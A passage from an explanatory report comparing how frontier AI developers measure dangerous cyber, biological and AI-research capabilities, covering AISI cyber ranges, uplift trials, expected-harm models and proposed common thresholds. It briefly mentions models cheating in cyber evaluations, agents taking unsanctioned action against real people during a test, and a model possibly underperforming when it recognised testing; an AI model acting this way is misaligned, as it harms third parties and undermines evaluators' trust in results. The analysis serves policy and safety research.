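Some conditions may instead have understated what the models could do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's description of the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them. But this applies only to performance in the test, and the models might do worse against a real company with a good security team. The NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into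 any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

The published Zero Energy results include no Claude or Gemini models, so they can't show whether a current Claude model would meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, or whether a Gemini model below its cyber CCL is weaker than Sol. AISI plans to test other companies' models. If one of them also solved every run, AISI would learn that it was in roughly the same class as Astra, which can't be established by comparing labels.

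### What a common protocol leaves unequal

Developers decide which unreleased models outsiders can test, and on what terms. When UK AISI first reported on Mythos Preview, it compared nine models on The Last Ones, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's cyber CCL can't be checked against that comparison. AISI can test Chinese open models without the developer's help once the weights are public, but AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before then, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those for the other models.

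Pre-release access can also be short. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. Four days is enough to run an existing test many times in parallel, but leaves little time to study how a new model works best or to build a scaffold for it. The developer may then release a later version than the one AISI tested.

Testing every model with the same protocol can still favour some over others. AISI thinks its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did no special work to bring out their abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got round this by asking again. CAISI tried to be fair by using DeepSeek's recommended settings. It still notes that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token budget. A low token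 budget may hold back the newest models most.

AISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about five months behind the best models on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it about eight months behind across five subjects. Both estimates could be right, because they measured different things. AISI also found that the model did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even when it came out.

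Models also solve the tests faster than testers can replace them. No model completed The Last Ones until April 2026, but by August several could. Zero Energy was completed the first time AISI used it, and success rates on it already can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. A perfect score is also imprecise, since twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. AISI can still compare times and costs, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was much quicker and cheaper. But cost is a poor measure of ability across companies because each company sets its own prices. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

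A common protocol also doesn't remove the problem of cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Scoring cheating by the same rule for every model is fairer than letting each developer choose, but the choice of rule can still change how the models rank, as METR's estimates for Sol showed. AISI also disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. That incident is evidence about the agents' behaviour rather than their capabilities.

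Biology has much less public testing of this kind. AISI has tested models' chemical and biological abilities since at least 2024, but judging by their titles, none of its blog posts from January to late November 2026 reports such a test of a named frontier model. Detailed results could show an attacker which model to use and for what, which may be a good reason not to publish them. But without them, outsiders are left with SecureBio's scores, which don't measure how much a model would help a novice.

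The same gap exists in cybersecurity. Zero Energy measured what the Astra models could do alone. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is what Google DeepMind's cyber CCL is about.

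## Trials with people and measurements inside the companies

In an uplift trial, testers give one group a model and a control group other resources, such as the internet, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Such trials come close to measuring what the thresholds for biological weapons describe. For automated AI research, the closest evidence comes from inside the companies, where staff already use the models in their own work. Both kinds of evidence are hard to compare across developers, because the results depend on the people as well as the model.

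### An uplift trial, step by step

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Each had 16 hours over three days. Twelve used Mythos Preview with its refusals removed, ten used Claude Opus 4.6, and a control group of six had only the internet. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols by itself. Graders scored each protocol on a 96-point rubric and checked it for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

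| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Anthropic would have considered it notable if the group using Mythos Preview had averaged below 1.8. The best protocol in that group had two critical failures, so even that one would not have worked as written. Anthropic adds that even experts would find a perfect protocol difficult to carry out.

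The participants were also much better trained than the people CB-1 covers, who might have only an undergraduate science degree. Novices could gain more from the model because they know less, or gain less because they can't spot its mistakes. Experts who tried Mythos Preview in a separate exercise thought it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this might be an illusion, since people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field.

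### Why a ratio can mislead

Anthropic's earlier trials compared the average score with the model to the average score without it, as a ratio. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a signal. They point out that these figures come from small samples and have no confidence intervals.

A small difference between the control groups could alone account for the difference between the two ratios. If participants with a model averaged 60 percent in both trials, a control group averaging 33 percent would give a ratio of 1.82, and one averaging 30.5 percent would give 1.97. The Opus 4.5 trial had 10 people with the model and 11 without. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the 95 percent range around 1.97 would run from about 1.5 to 2.6, too wide to tell whether the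 true ratio was above or below 2.

A ratio also depends on how well people do without the model:

| | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio | Gain | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A | 20% | 40% | 2.0 | 20 points | 25% |
| Trial B | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 33% |

In both trials, the model helps 20 more people in every hundred succeed. A company that waits for a ratio of 2 would react to trial A but not to trial B, although B's model prevents a larger share of the failures. If more than half of the control group succeeded, no model could reach a ratio of 2. Two developers could therefore report different ratios because one chose an easier task or recruited more skilled participants.

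The choice of measure matters even within one trial. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview results, the control group averaged 0.27 of the available points and the model working alone averaged 0.68, about 2.5 times as much and above the earlier signal of 2. But the model's solo runs also averaged 4.0 critical failures, more than twice the mark Anthropic had set for people using the model. The 2.5 ratio doesn't measure uplift, because it compares the model working alone with people who didn't have it.

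Anthropic couldn't keep conditions constant even across its own trials. Biologists using Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5, but the earlier group had four days instead of three. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 might also have recognised that it was being tested and underperformed, or that the decline might be due to chance.

### Small panels of experts

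Anthropic uses expert judgement for novel weapons, where no published protocol exists to grade against. Ten PhD-level biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. The graders found no plan that had both benefited greatly from the model's help and was likely to succeed. In several cases, the model had elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it.

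More than a dozen other experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median was 2, two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic would have counted the result as a meaningful signal of CB-2 ability if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given a 4.

Results from such small panels can depend on who takes part. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* argues that Anthropic's CB-2 finding for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. If Anthropic applied the same rule to those three, all three would have had to give the top rating, so one sceptic could have prevented the signal. In June, Anthropic had already called its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

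Anterola and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that only Anthropic was running expert uplift trials. OpenAI published a trial with people in January 2024, but it tested written planning and finding information, with models that are now long out of date. OpenAI relied on question sets for GPT-6 Astra. Google DeepMind's exercise with experts acting as attackers can show what a model offers but doesn't measure how people would do without it. So neither company has a recent ratio to compare with Anthropic's 1.97.

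### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of laboratory work, which didn't come from a developer. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

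The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped with its design and operations.

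| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture comes close (*p* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing the chance of success, having no effect, or more than doubling it. The estimate gives about an 85 percent chance that AI helps at least a little. Participants with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

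The trial was too small to rule out a considerable effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group to complete it, but only about a third that many did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

A computer-based study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, the novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give.

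The two studies may be compatible. Even with a good answer, someone working in a laboratory still has to keep cells sterile and notice when they look unhealthy. Participants in both of Hong's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If one developer reported a computer-based trial and another a laboratory trial, the first developer's model would probably look more dangerous, even if both had tested the same model.

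#### Results by developer

Hong and colleagues let participants use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI and switch at any time. At the start, these included the Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last weeks. None had safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched on. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7 percent of the tokens, Google's for 32.6 percent and Anthropic's for 25.7 percent.

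These shares show which models people used, but not which models helped them most. Sorting the successes by each participant's favourite model wouldn't separate the model's effect from the participant's skill, because participants chose their own models. If the most able students preferred Claude, Claude would look more helpful than it was.

Randomly assigning each participant to a single developer would have left the researchers with about 26 people in each of three groups. With groups that small, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points on the cell culture task could easily be chance. A trial would need almost 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 40 percent success rate from a 50 percent one, or nearly 1,200 people for three developers, not counting a control group.

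A trial of one developer's model avoids the problem of choice, but it can't rank developers by itself. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) compared people using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with people using only the internet, but its trial had too few participants for a statistically significant result. A matching trial of a Claude or Gemini model would need the same task, the same kind of participants and the same amount of time. The reports on both trials would need to include each group's success rate as well as ratios.

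Computer-based tasks would make a comparison cheaper. Each participant could use a different developer's model for each task, in random order, so that differences in skill between participants would mostly cancel out. But these tasks would measure a model's help with planning rather than with laboratory work, and Hong's results suggest that a model's help with one can differ greatly from its help with the other.

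### What companies count as automated research

For AI research, each company measures something different:

| Company | What it measures | Who judges | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's own models | 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February |
| Anthropic | Whether AI has doubled the rate of progress | Anthropic | Not as of August 2026 |
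| OpenAI | Whether it has an "automated research intern" | OpenAI | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Whether AI has significantly accelerated its research from end to end | Google | No, for Gemini 4 Argon |

In September, Anthropic published the share of research that Claude leads, under human supervision, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI announced its result the same month in *Research acceleration*, which defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. According to Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

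OpenAI's standard describes what a system can do, while Anthropic's share describes how a company uses one. The two announcements don't show whether Claude meets OpenAI's definition of an intern, or whether OpenAI's agents lead more or less than 26 percent of the company's research. A company could also raise its share by letting the same model lead more projects.

The share also depends on the unit counted, such as projects or working days. Suppose Claude led 26 of 100 projects, and those took one day each while the other 74 took five days each. Claude would have led 26 percent of the projects but less than 7 percent of the working days.

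Even if Claude leads a substantial share of the research, the effect on speed can be modest. If the work Claude leads took no time and the other 74 percent took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Claude may also speed up the other 74 percent, so this isn't an upper limit, but it helps explain how Claude could lead a quarter of the research without doubling its pace. The amount of code a model writes is an even less reliable guide to research speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebases when the company didn't believe its research was moving twice as fast.

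### Testing for a doubling

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview shows how much judgement a test for doubled progress involves. Anthropic tracked its models on its own version of Epoch's index, using hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and divided the recent rate of improvement by the earlier rate. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the recent period began.

Most of that range is above 2, but Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold, which counts only acceleration caused by AI. It interviewed the people behind the main advances and attributed the gains to human research, but admits that it can't substantiate this publicly because the details are sensitive. It also argues that the measurement is backward-looking, since any help in building Mythos Preview would have come from earlier models.

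Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a fourfold increase in progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimates that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger. A simple formula shows what this implies:

increase in progress = (increase in productivity)^*k*

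If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double the rate of progress, *k* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. If *k* were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double the rate. Two companies could survey their staff, get the same answer and reach opposite conclusions because they assumed different values of *k*.

Staff opinion is also unstable. In Anthropic's survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after further discussion with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but didn't hold that discussion. Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution also turned out to be overstated when Anthropic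 investigated them.

Outsiders can examine some of the private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from its public risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. As with system cards, comparing companies would require the same reviewer to see equivalent evidence from each.

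### A common protocol for AI research

Evaluators could compare the models themselves by giving them the same unpublished research problems. An outside tester did something similar with two Claude models, using a machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. A comparison between developers would need equal conditions for every model, including the same amount of human help, and graders who didn't know which model produced which work. It would also need several problems, because a single one might suit a particular model. The tester's problem was also unusually easy to automate, since the model could check its results quickly.

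Comparing the effect on the companies would require a different design. The companies would have to agree on what it means for a model to lead a project and on whether to count projects, hours or computing power. Outside raters could then apply those definitions to a random sample of each company's work. To estimate the speed-up, each company could randomly decide which tasks its staff may do with AI and compare how long tasks take with and without it. Task times would leave out the effect of computing power on overall progress, so the companies would also need a shared method for estimating *k*. Even then, the same model might speed up one company more than another, because one has more spare computing power or more work that is easy to delegate.

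## Harm models that put thresholds on one scale

Uplift ratios, completed cyber ranges and estimates of research speed have no common unit, so readers can't convert one company's evidence into another's. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed expected harm, the average damage an AI model would add in a year, as a common unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Readers could then use dollars or casualties to compare an ability threshold such as OpenAI's High with an outcome threshold such as Google DeepMind's CCL.

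The proposal builds on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which suggested that limits on risk could help developers set their capability thresholds. Developers would still test capabilities, which are easier to evaluate than risk.

### From a test score to expected harm

The method comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), whose *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has six steps:

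1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per success.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI, mainly from records of past incidents.
4. Choose indicators of AI ability, usually benchmarks that are unsaturated, accepted by other researchers and relevant to the attack.
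5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the answers into a range of possible totals.

In the fifth step, an expert might see the hardest benchmark task that an imagined model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, discusses them with the others, and revises them. In the last step, a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm each time.

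This work can take experts up to a month of part-time effort for one scenario. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine scenarios. The results suggested that the AI available at the time increased harm in seven of the nine. The language models' estimates of total risk were lower than the human experts', and the paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

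### The cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues calculate harm for each type of attack, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model:

added harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

*N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that each succeeds, and *h* is the harm per success. The subscript 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. The exposure factor, *s*, is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public service.

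They apply this to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. Their baseline is $500 billion of cybercrime damage a year worldwide, which they divide among ten types of attack. The table shows the attempts that AI would add and the resulting harm:

| Type of attack | Extra attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
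| Common malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller companies | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four kinds of advanced attack | About 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

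The total is $67.9 billion. The first four rows, which cover common attacks that need relatively little skill, account for $49.65 billion, or 73 percent.

These numbers are Anterola and colleagues' own priors, or starting guesses, chosen to illustrate the method. They adjusted the guesses for existing attacks until the ten types added up to $500 billion. That baseline is very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Because every result is proportional to the baseline, the added harm could be from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, before counting any error in the other guesses. Anterola and colleagues also left out the expert panels and the simulation, the two steps in the original method that were meant to deal with such uncertainty.

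The formula includes the improvement in attempts that criminals would have made anyway, but the calculation counts only the attempts that AI adds. In phishing, the baseline is 80 million attempts with a 10 percent success rate. If AI raised that rate to 12 percent, the rate used for the extra attempts, existing phishing would cause another $16 billion of damage. Including this damage would nearly double the figure in the phishing row.

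The 60 percent success rate against large companies comes from the cyber range The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. The range had no defenders, so the rate is probably too high for real companies. Elsewhere in the paper, Anterola and colleagues estimate the same rate at 8.4 percent by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. They leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. Using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52.4 billion.

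The range result affects only two rows, so the total doesn't fall further. For a model at the level of GPT-5.5, which completed the range in two of ten attempts according to the paper, the total is $55.9 billion. For a model that never completes the range, it is still $49.9 billion, because the guesses about phishing, malware and fraud stay the same. The dollar figure is therefore a poor way to rank leading models by their hacking ability.

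### Release conditions

The exposure factor lets readers compare the danger from different ways of releasing the same model, which the companies' capability levels don't allow.

| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Range from the baseline alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through a public service | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
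| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

How a model is released can matter more than how capable it is. By these figures, releasing an open-weight model at GPT-5.5's level would add about $112 billion of harm a year, far more than offering Mythos Preview through a public service would.

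Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion a year as a reference for acceptable harm. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce the exposure of a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5 percent of public access (1/67.9). The limit would be 7.4 percent with the lowest baseline and 0.74 percent with the highest.

Vetting customers appears to achieve this, but the result depends on further guesses. The factor for vetted access is smallest for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass identity checks, and largest for state attackers, who could pose as legitimate customers. For the skilled criminals in the large-company rows, it is 0.9 percent. If the true figure were 5 percent, the total for vetted access would be about $1.05 billion, just over the reference. A developer could check the figure by measuring how often false identities pass its checks and how often attackers get round its monitoring.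 Anterola and colleagues treat the 1.5 percent as a target for such audits and don't claim that any existing programme meets it.

### How much the result proves

The finding that harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion reference is robust, mainly because the reference is low. It is only 0.2 percent of the $500 billion baseline, while the guesses above imply a 13.6 percent increase in cybercrime. Even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. Nearly any useful hacking assistant would exceed the reference, so it can't be used to tell which one is most dangerous.

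The formula can estimate the harm, but someone has to decide how much is tolerable, and a different reference would reverse the finding. OpenAI defines harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises the company for not explicitly linking its capability thresholds to this definition. If the limit were $200 billion a year, the lowest reading of "hundreds of billions", public access to Mythos Preview would be acceptable across the whole range of baselines.

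The $1 billion figure comes from California's Senate Bill 53, where it refers to damage in a single incident. Anterola and colleagues compare it with a year's total and acknowledge the mismatch. The phishing row includes nearly two million successful attacks, each causing far less than $1 billion of damage. Only two of the ten types of attack cause more than that per success: disruption of critical infrastructure and compromise of systems on a national scale. Together they add less than $10 million of expected harm a year, because their calculated rate of AI-assisted success is extremely low. Incidents large enough to meet the law's threshold therefore hardly affect the total. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare, extreme events separately.

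The calculation also leaves out how AI can help defenders find flaws, repair software and detect intrusions. This omission matters most for phishing and common malware, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented half of the added harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion from more skilled attacks would remain.

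However, this adjustment doesn't account for defensive AI reducing the cybercrime that would have happened anyway. If AI prevented 14 percent of the $500 billion baseline, the benefit would outweigh all the added harm, and releasing the model could be safer than withholding it. Nobody has shown that AI defences work that well, but the calculation can't rule it out. Restricting a model to vetted users also makes it harder for small companies to use it to protect themselves.

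### Three proposed floors

The practical aim is a set of common thresholds, each with a shared way of measuring it. A developer that reached one would have to add safeguards, but could set a stricter one for itself.

#### Cyberattacks

The first cyber floor would apply when a model completes The Last Ones at least once within 100 million tokens. Testers would specify the agent software and the number of runs in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have reached this floor in April 2026, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had the same obligation, even though Anthropic had no cyber threshold. Higher floors would cover models that find new flaws on their own and models that break into hardened targets from start to finish.

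Anterola and colleagues say this floor doesn't depend on the dollar calculation. They base it on the change from models that never completed the range to models that sometimes did. That is a better basis than the guesses about phishing, but it means the harm model did little to determine the floor.

They require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run isn't enough to reach the floor. The rule doesn't prevent this, because with the exact method they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. For one success in ten, it is about 0.25 percent. Kimi K3, which completed one run in ten, would therefore reach the floor, while Claude Opus 4.6, which got almost as far on average, would not. If the rule required a lower end above 5 percent, a model would need three successes in ten.

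The result also depends on the number of runs. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent has about a 40 percent chance of completing the range at least once in ten runs and a 92 percent chance in 50. A developer that wanted to avoid the floor would prefer ten runs, so an outside body would have to set the number for all developers.

Relying on one range has other drawbacks. Developers could train their models for it, deliberately or not, and the floor doesn't distinguish between models that reach it. Adding a second range would make the result less dependent on one network, as long as testers decided beforehand how to combine the two.

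#### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues could not set a usable floor for biology. They found no unsaturated test that other researchers had validated and that covered every stage of an attack. Anthropic's uplift trials came closest, but they aren't standardised, and outsiders can't repeat them.

Models of biological attacks also lack a baseline. Researchers can count cyberattacks and estimate their cost, but sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success are all hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but nobody can check the estimates against real attacks.

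The paper does describe a possible floor. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and a simulation would combine their estimates. The floor might apply if the overall chance of success at least doubled, even allowing for uncertainty, and if the improvement came mainly from the stages of obtaining materials, preparing the agent or spreading it. Anterola and colleagues focus on these stages because they think practical difficulties there are what stop most attackers, in which case better planning would make little difference.

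Their formula only partly supports this argument. It calculates the chance of a successful attack by multiplying the chances of success at each stage. Suppose an attacker has a 25 percent chance of producing a sound plan and a one in 1,000 chance of completing every other stage. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise the overall chance from one in 4,000 to one in 1,000. Success would still be very unlikely, but the expected harm would quadruple. Planning help can be dismissed only if attackers could already plan well without AI, or if even the higher risk is small enough to accept.

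Treating each stage as a single obstacle can also make an attack look harder than it is. If an attacker tries two independent routes to obtain a pathogen, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of obtaining it is 19 percent.

#### Automated AI research

Anterola and colleagues use the rate of progress here instead of expected harm, because there is no particular attack to model. Their floor applies when a company's models improve at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. This floor follows from their conversion between OpenAI's and Anthropic's speed tests.

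They try it on Mythos Preview using the capability index in Anthropic's system card. The model scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, so scores rose at a rate of 43.6 points a year. From Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they rose at 16.4 points a year. Progress was 2.66 times as fast as before, well short of the floor of five. To reach that floor, Mythos Preview would have needed a gain of about 30 points instead of 16.

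This is the easiest of the three floors to apply, because outsiders can calculate it from published scores and release dates. But it doesn't identify the cause of the faster progress, which might be more computing power. Anterola and colleagues argue that a sudden acceleration would justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since other dangers would grow faster too. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

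The floor would take effect late, because it measures only improvements a company has already made. It would not have applied to Anthropic's declaration in November 2026, which was based on expected progress. A company that relied on this floor alone could double or triple its pace indefinitely without having to add safeguards.

### Separate scales or a common minimum

Separate scales are useful partly because companies face different risks. A developer that lets anyone download its models needs to consider attackers who retrain them, while one that serves a few vetted customers may worry more about theft. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) derives thresholds from plausible routes to harm and predicts that they will change as society adapts to more capable AI. A common rule would be harder to revise because several companies or governments would have to agree on each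 change.

Separate scales also let companies try different policies while nobody knows which works best. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that this variety makes coordination and standardisation harder but may reveal which approaches are most effective. For that to happen, companies would have to publish enough for others to compare results. They would also have to measure outcomes in similar ways, which most don't yet do.

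Another concern is that a figure such as $67.9 billion looks more certain than "severe", although it rests on guesses. A regulator might adopt it without the accompanying warnings. The argument for using numbers is that critics can challenge a particular guess, such as the 0.9 percent exposure of skilled criminals, and replace it with better evidence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a second possible method, which sets risk thresholds using a network of linked probabilities.

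The main argument for a common minimum is that companies face competitive pressure to match a rival's weaker threshold. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge that their own precautions have limited effect if other developers don't take similar ones. A common minimum would limit how far standards could fall while still letting companies be stricter. It would also come closer to meeting the test in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on a model.

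In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called limits on risk the most direct kind of threshold but judged them hard to implement, because AI lacks the historical data and well-understood failures that aviation regulators rely on. It described capability thresholds as "an effective compromise" for now, and said that any limit on risk should follow discussions among developers, governments and others.

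Three months later, the Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging consensus on one biological threshold. Six member companies used slight variations of the same threshold, which a model reaches if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The Forum acknowledged that nobody had defined "significant", which makes comparison between companies harder, and that the right baseline was still an open question. The members had therefore agreed on a description of the danger but still lacked an agreed cut-off and test, which Anterola and colleagues are trying to supply.

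Regulators do have some common thresholds, but these mostly measure the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. These thresholds determine which developers have extra duties but don't measure how dangerous a model is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that such rules, like the developers' frameworks, barely address who may obtain a dangerous capability.

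California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophe the same way for every developer it covers but lets each choose its own capability thresholds. It can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a minimum standard shared with its competitors. Anterola and colleagues found no law or agreement that could enforce such a standard. They suggest that the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to the California law might eventually enforce one, if an oversight body could demand audits and impose penalties.

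## Public rankings of the most dangerous model

No regulator enforces a common minimum for dangerous capabilities, so people who want to know which model is most dangerous often consult published rankings. Some organisations grade companies, others test how often models refuse harmful requests, and journalists draw conclusions from what developers announce. These sources can point to different models because they measure different things.

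### The parts of "dangerous"

How dangerous a model is depends on at least four things:

- its ability, or what it can do or help someone do
- its safeguards, such as refusals, filters and monitoring
- access, or who can use it
- its own behaviour when nobody has asked it to do harm

Access to a model can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners, at the US government's request, then released it to the public on 9 July 2026, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The model's ability presumably didn't change that day, but far more people could misuse it. Limits on access can also fail. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but The Week's *AI arms race* reports that the company was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access through a vendor.

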